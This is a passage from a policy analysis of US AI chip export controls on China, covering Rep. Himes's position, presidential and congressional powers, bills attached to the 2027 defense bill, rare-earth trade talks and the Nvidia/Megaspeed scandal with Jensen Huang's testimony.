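Supporters of the restrictions can accept much of this. Describing the controls as a speed bump fits Himes's argument, because he asked only for a slower flow of chips and a longer lead. Chatham House objects to treating chips as a permanent bottleneck, but Himes said the American lead would end. Chatham House also accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' compute, and two of its proposed additions, training limits and checks on cloud customers, would also control compute.

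Hsu is less convincing on what holds China back. China builds power stations quickly, and the leaders of its AI companies have said chips are their main constraint. China also makes too few chips to deploy AI widely without running short. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 fits Hsu's account, but Chinese companies were willing to pay three times the old price for it.

The alternatives to chip restrictions also have weaknesses. Research funding and new power stations take years to have an effect. Distillation is hard to block because a model's answers are easy to copy. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that few factories can make, though some still reach China despite the restrictions.

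| Measure | Main effect | How soon it acts | Bearing on "only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking distillation | Slows China | Months | Counts against it |
| Limiting access to top models | Slows China | Hours, but only until open models catch up | Complement |
| Power and data centers | Speeds up the US | Years | Counts against it |
| Adoption by businesses | Speeds up the US | Years | Complement, because it needs chips |
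| Research funding | Speeds up the US | Up to a decade or more | Counts against it only in the long run |
| Skilled immigration | Can do both | Months to years | Counts against it, though the size of the effect is unclear |
| Cooperation with allies | Mostly slows China | Months to years | Complement, because it helps enforce the restrictions |

Blocking distillation is the strongest evidence against "only" because it has apparently delayed a major Chinese model within a year. Himes could answer that companies do most of that work, and most of the building at home, so the government doesn't control either lever the way it controls export licenses. That distinction is fair, but the government can still clarify antitrust law, blacklist distillers and make it easier or harder to build power lines.

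## The powers of the president and Congress over chip exports

The president and his appointees decide how many chips go to China, though Himes can argue for sending fewer. Congress gave them that power and can take some of it back. In early December 2026, Congress was close to doing so through the annual defense bill, which was set to ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

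### The 2018 act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. The Commerce Department exercises most of that power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can change its rules or grant a license without a vote in Congress.

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and be ready to defend the final version in court. The act exempts export controls from most of these requirements. BIS could therefore put its November rule on rented chips into force the day it was published, and companies have little chance of overturning such a rule in court. The same freedom let the Trump administration stop sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agree to allow them again in July.

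The act does limit the president in one small way, by forbidding fees for license applications. That may be another reason the administration collects its 25 percent charge on H200s as a tariff.

Congress can find out what BIS is doing more easily than it can stop the agency. The act requires the government to share license information with the responsible committees when the chairman or the senior minority member asks. In the House, this is the Foreign Affairs Committee, whose chairman, Brian Mast, published the H200 records in November. Committees can also compel officials to testify, but neither step cancels a license.

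Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to change the rules against the president's wishes, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. It cannot give itself the right to overrule BIS directly, because the Supreme Court decided in 1983 that Congress can reverse an executive decision only with a measure that the president can veto.

### Chips and rare earths in the trade talks

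Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and fighter jets. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May because of the resulting shortage.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva that month and in London in June. In July the administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a reporter that the chips had gone into "the trade deals with the magnets", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip". Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois and Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrats on the China and Foreign Affairs committees, quoted both remarks in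 a letter to Lutnick signed on July 27 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

They objected that Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified in June that his bureau based its controls on national security and foreign policy, not on leverage in trade talks. They argued that the administration either was letting China have chips it considered dangerous or had restricted an American company just to have something to trade. They also cited a New York Times report that Trump made the decision during an hourlong meeting with Jensen Huang, which would mean he had not consulted the departments that review licenses.

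The two Democrats left out a third possibility, that officials thought the H20 posed a real but limited risk and accepted it to get magnets that American weapons makers need. The act lists foreign policy as a ground for controls, so such a trade is not obviously illegal. But Bessent's defense was that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. If he was right, the April restriction had cost Nvidia sales and done little for security.

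The letter's warning about allies is harder to answer, because the Dutch and Japanese governments have less reason to give up sales of chipmaking equipment if Washington may trade away its own restrictions.

China can also do harm faster in such a dispute. A shortage of magnets can stop an American assembly line within weeks, whereas a shortage of chips delays Chinese models by months, and outsiders may take a year to notice the effect. The United States can open mines and refineries, but that takes years. In the autumn of 2025 China expanded its rare earth controls. The two governments then agreed to suspend the new controls, along with the American rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

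Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, again in September 2026. Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, held a news conference to press Trump on AI export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Two months later BIS restricted chip rentals anyway, so China's leverage does not prevent every new control.

### The bills before Congress

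Four bills would reduce the president's freedom to decide. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Current law covers exporting goods and transferring them abroad. The bill would also cover giving someone access to controlled goods over a network, so BIS could require a license from the cloud company instead of only threatening to withhold future chips.

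The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal where chips go after export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose among several methods, including auditing the buyer's site or measuring how quickly a chip responds to a message.

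The second method works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so

greatest possible distance in kilometers = 150 × response time in milliseconds.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers, a range that includes the data centers of Johor in Malaysia. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would need at least 30 milliseconds. The chip also needs a secret key, or another computer could answer for it. A slow response does not prove smuggling, because networks are often slow. Response time also does not show who is renting the chip.

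Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't require surprise ones. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. Chip production is growing so fast that a year's delay would let a great many chips leave untracked.

The AI Overwatch Act would limit the president most directly. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in overseas data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS already refuses nearly all applications to sell Blackwells to China, so the ban might change little at first. It would mainly stop the president from offering those chips in a trade deal. In August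 2025 Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened Blackwell.

For other advanced chips, such as the H200, the bill would give Congress 30 days to block a license. This check would probably be weak because the president could veto the attempt. Congress has a similar right to review arms sales. In 2019 it passed three resolutions to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him.

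The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China by ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened the ban to a requirement for American permission, which returns the decision to the executive branch.

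| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS license cloud access to chips | Passed the House in January, but not among the three bills reported to be in the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires checks on where exported chips are | Agreed for the defense bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months and lets Congress review other licenses | Agreed for the defense bill |
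| MATCH Act | Tightens controls on foreign chipmaking equipment | Agreed for the defense bill, with softer rules on servicing |

### The defense bill

Lawmakers often attach other measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A president who objects to one part has to veto the whole bill. Trump did that in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

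In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH acts to the 2027 defense bill. Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

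Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia, with White House support, had already kept the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill in 2025. That act would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American customers first. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, also opposed adding the new measures. He argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that Congress could protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

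The bills had supporters in both parties. Warren backed all three, and Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana championed AI Overwatch. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), three Republican House chairmen, Mast, John Moolenaar of the China committee and Rick Crawford of the Intelligence Committee, called for all three bills and the Remote Access Security Act.

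Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the chip measures needed. He first signaled his support on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Leaders expected to release the defense bill's final text within days. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill, and Trump had to sign or veto it.

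### The Nvidia affair

By then a scandal had weakened Nvidia's ability to lobby. In early November news organizations reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She founded Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the center of a criminal inquiry into possible chip smuggling. According to a Guardian report reposted by VoteWiser, US intelligence believes that Chinese services recruited her as a spy.

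The Chinese government denies this. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang said Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Investigators have not publicly settled whether it did.

The reports cut Nvidia's market value by more than $330 billion when trading opened. Jensen Huang then left as chief executive. The Guardian calls his departure an ouster, while ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026) says he resigned. Later in November the board voted unanimously to bring him back, after Silicon Valley leaders campaigned for him and Trump called into the board meeting. Trump said US officials believed Huang posed no national security risk.

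Members of both parties objected to a president helping to choose the head of a company whose exports his administration licenses. Trump also had a financial interest, as he held between $13 million and $58 million in Nvidia shares at the end of 2025. Himes suggested on CNN that Trump was probably thinking of his portfolio, but the published remarks include no evidence of that.

Within the administration, Bessent blamed Lutnick's department for delaying restrictions on some Nvidia chips and for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. The dispute may help explain why BIS did not write the November rule, though officials outside BIS could have started drafting it before the scandal.

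### Jensen Huang's testimony

On December 1, Jensen Huang spent 12 hours in a closed interview with the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the China committee. *Jensen Huang faces lawmakers, denies providing sensitive information to alleged spy* (Boggs and St. George, 2026) reports that some Democrats protested that they had been shut out, although the senior Democrats on both committees helped lead the questioning.

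Democrats and Republicans published different accounts of what Jensen Huang said about smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. In House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Meeks said Huang now agreed, under oath, that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang said only that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, and refused to say whether he stood by his earlier statement. Two days later he acknowledged at a public Senate hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, so the difference between the accounts no longer matters much.

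The Republicans also reported that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. At least once in China, Alice Huang had unmonitored access to his phone and computer, which held confidential company information. This gave her an opportunity to take secrets, but it doesn't show that she took any. Mast accused him of "willful blindness" to national security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026).

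Democrats focused on the administration. Meeks said the White House had asked Nvidia to donate to its new ballroom, and that Nvidia did so shortly before Trump allowed H200 sales to China. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that Nvidia donated in exchange for the approval, since it had been lobbying for the sales for months. Jensen Huang testified that nobody from the administration had contacted him or Nvidia's staff, although Trump had spoken of a thorough investigation that cleared Huang. Investigators can examine intelligence without alerting the person concerned, but it would be odd to clear him without questioning him.

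Jensen Huang repeatedly told the committees that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for obeying export controls. Teter contradicted him in testimony on December 2, according to PBS News' *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026).

### Whether the scandal changed the votes

Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, saw the affair as a chance to close loopholes that Washington had protected. Members had already moved to add three of the bills to the defense bill four months before the scandal broke, but the scandal may have weakened the opposition. On November 30, the day before Himes's interview, Nvidia announced broader export control programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). The company will require many cloud customers outside the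 United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits, which is close to what the Chip Security Act would require.

At the Senate hearing, Banks reminded Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and complained that "now you're saying you're for it". Scott had endorsed the measures shortly before opening that hearing. Both the scandal and the softer servicing rules may have helped persuade him.

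### Himes's record and his meeting with Jensen Huang

Himes's statements are better evidence of his position than the House vote on the Remote Access Security Act. Because 369 members supported the bill, the vote is weak evidence of how strongly he favors restrictions, whether or not he was among them. He has consistently criticized the chip sales. On November 29 he told CNN he wanted to ask Lutnick why he was "cheerleading" the sales while the administration claimed to want to keep the American lead in AI.

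He was less interested in Jensen Huang than in Alice Huang, whom he called a "bridge" between Nvidia and the Chinese. He wanted to know what she had learned about Nvidia's research and release dates, and whether she had pressed Jensen Huang to sell chips to companies that passed them on to China. He doubted that Congress would question her, because he did not expect her to return to the United States soon.

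On December 2, Jensen Huang met Himes alone for 45 minutes, at Huang's request. The meeting angered Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee* (2026). Crawford was one of the three chairmen who had demanded in November that Huang appear before Congress.

Himes said afterward that he still had no good answer on whether the government had opened a first-rate counterintelligence investigation when a memo from the secretary of state suggested a security risk. He also said they had talked at length about chip supply chains in China, which he called "really really leaky". If he still holds to his remark at Brookings, he thinks the restrictions can work despite serious leaks.

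When Himes becomes chairman in January 2027, he will be able to pursue the investigation himself by summoning intelligence officials and asking what they knew about Megaspeed, when they knew it and whom they told. His committee could also use the annual intelligence bill to require the agencies to estimate regularly how many restricted chips reach China and how they get there.
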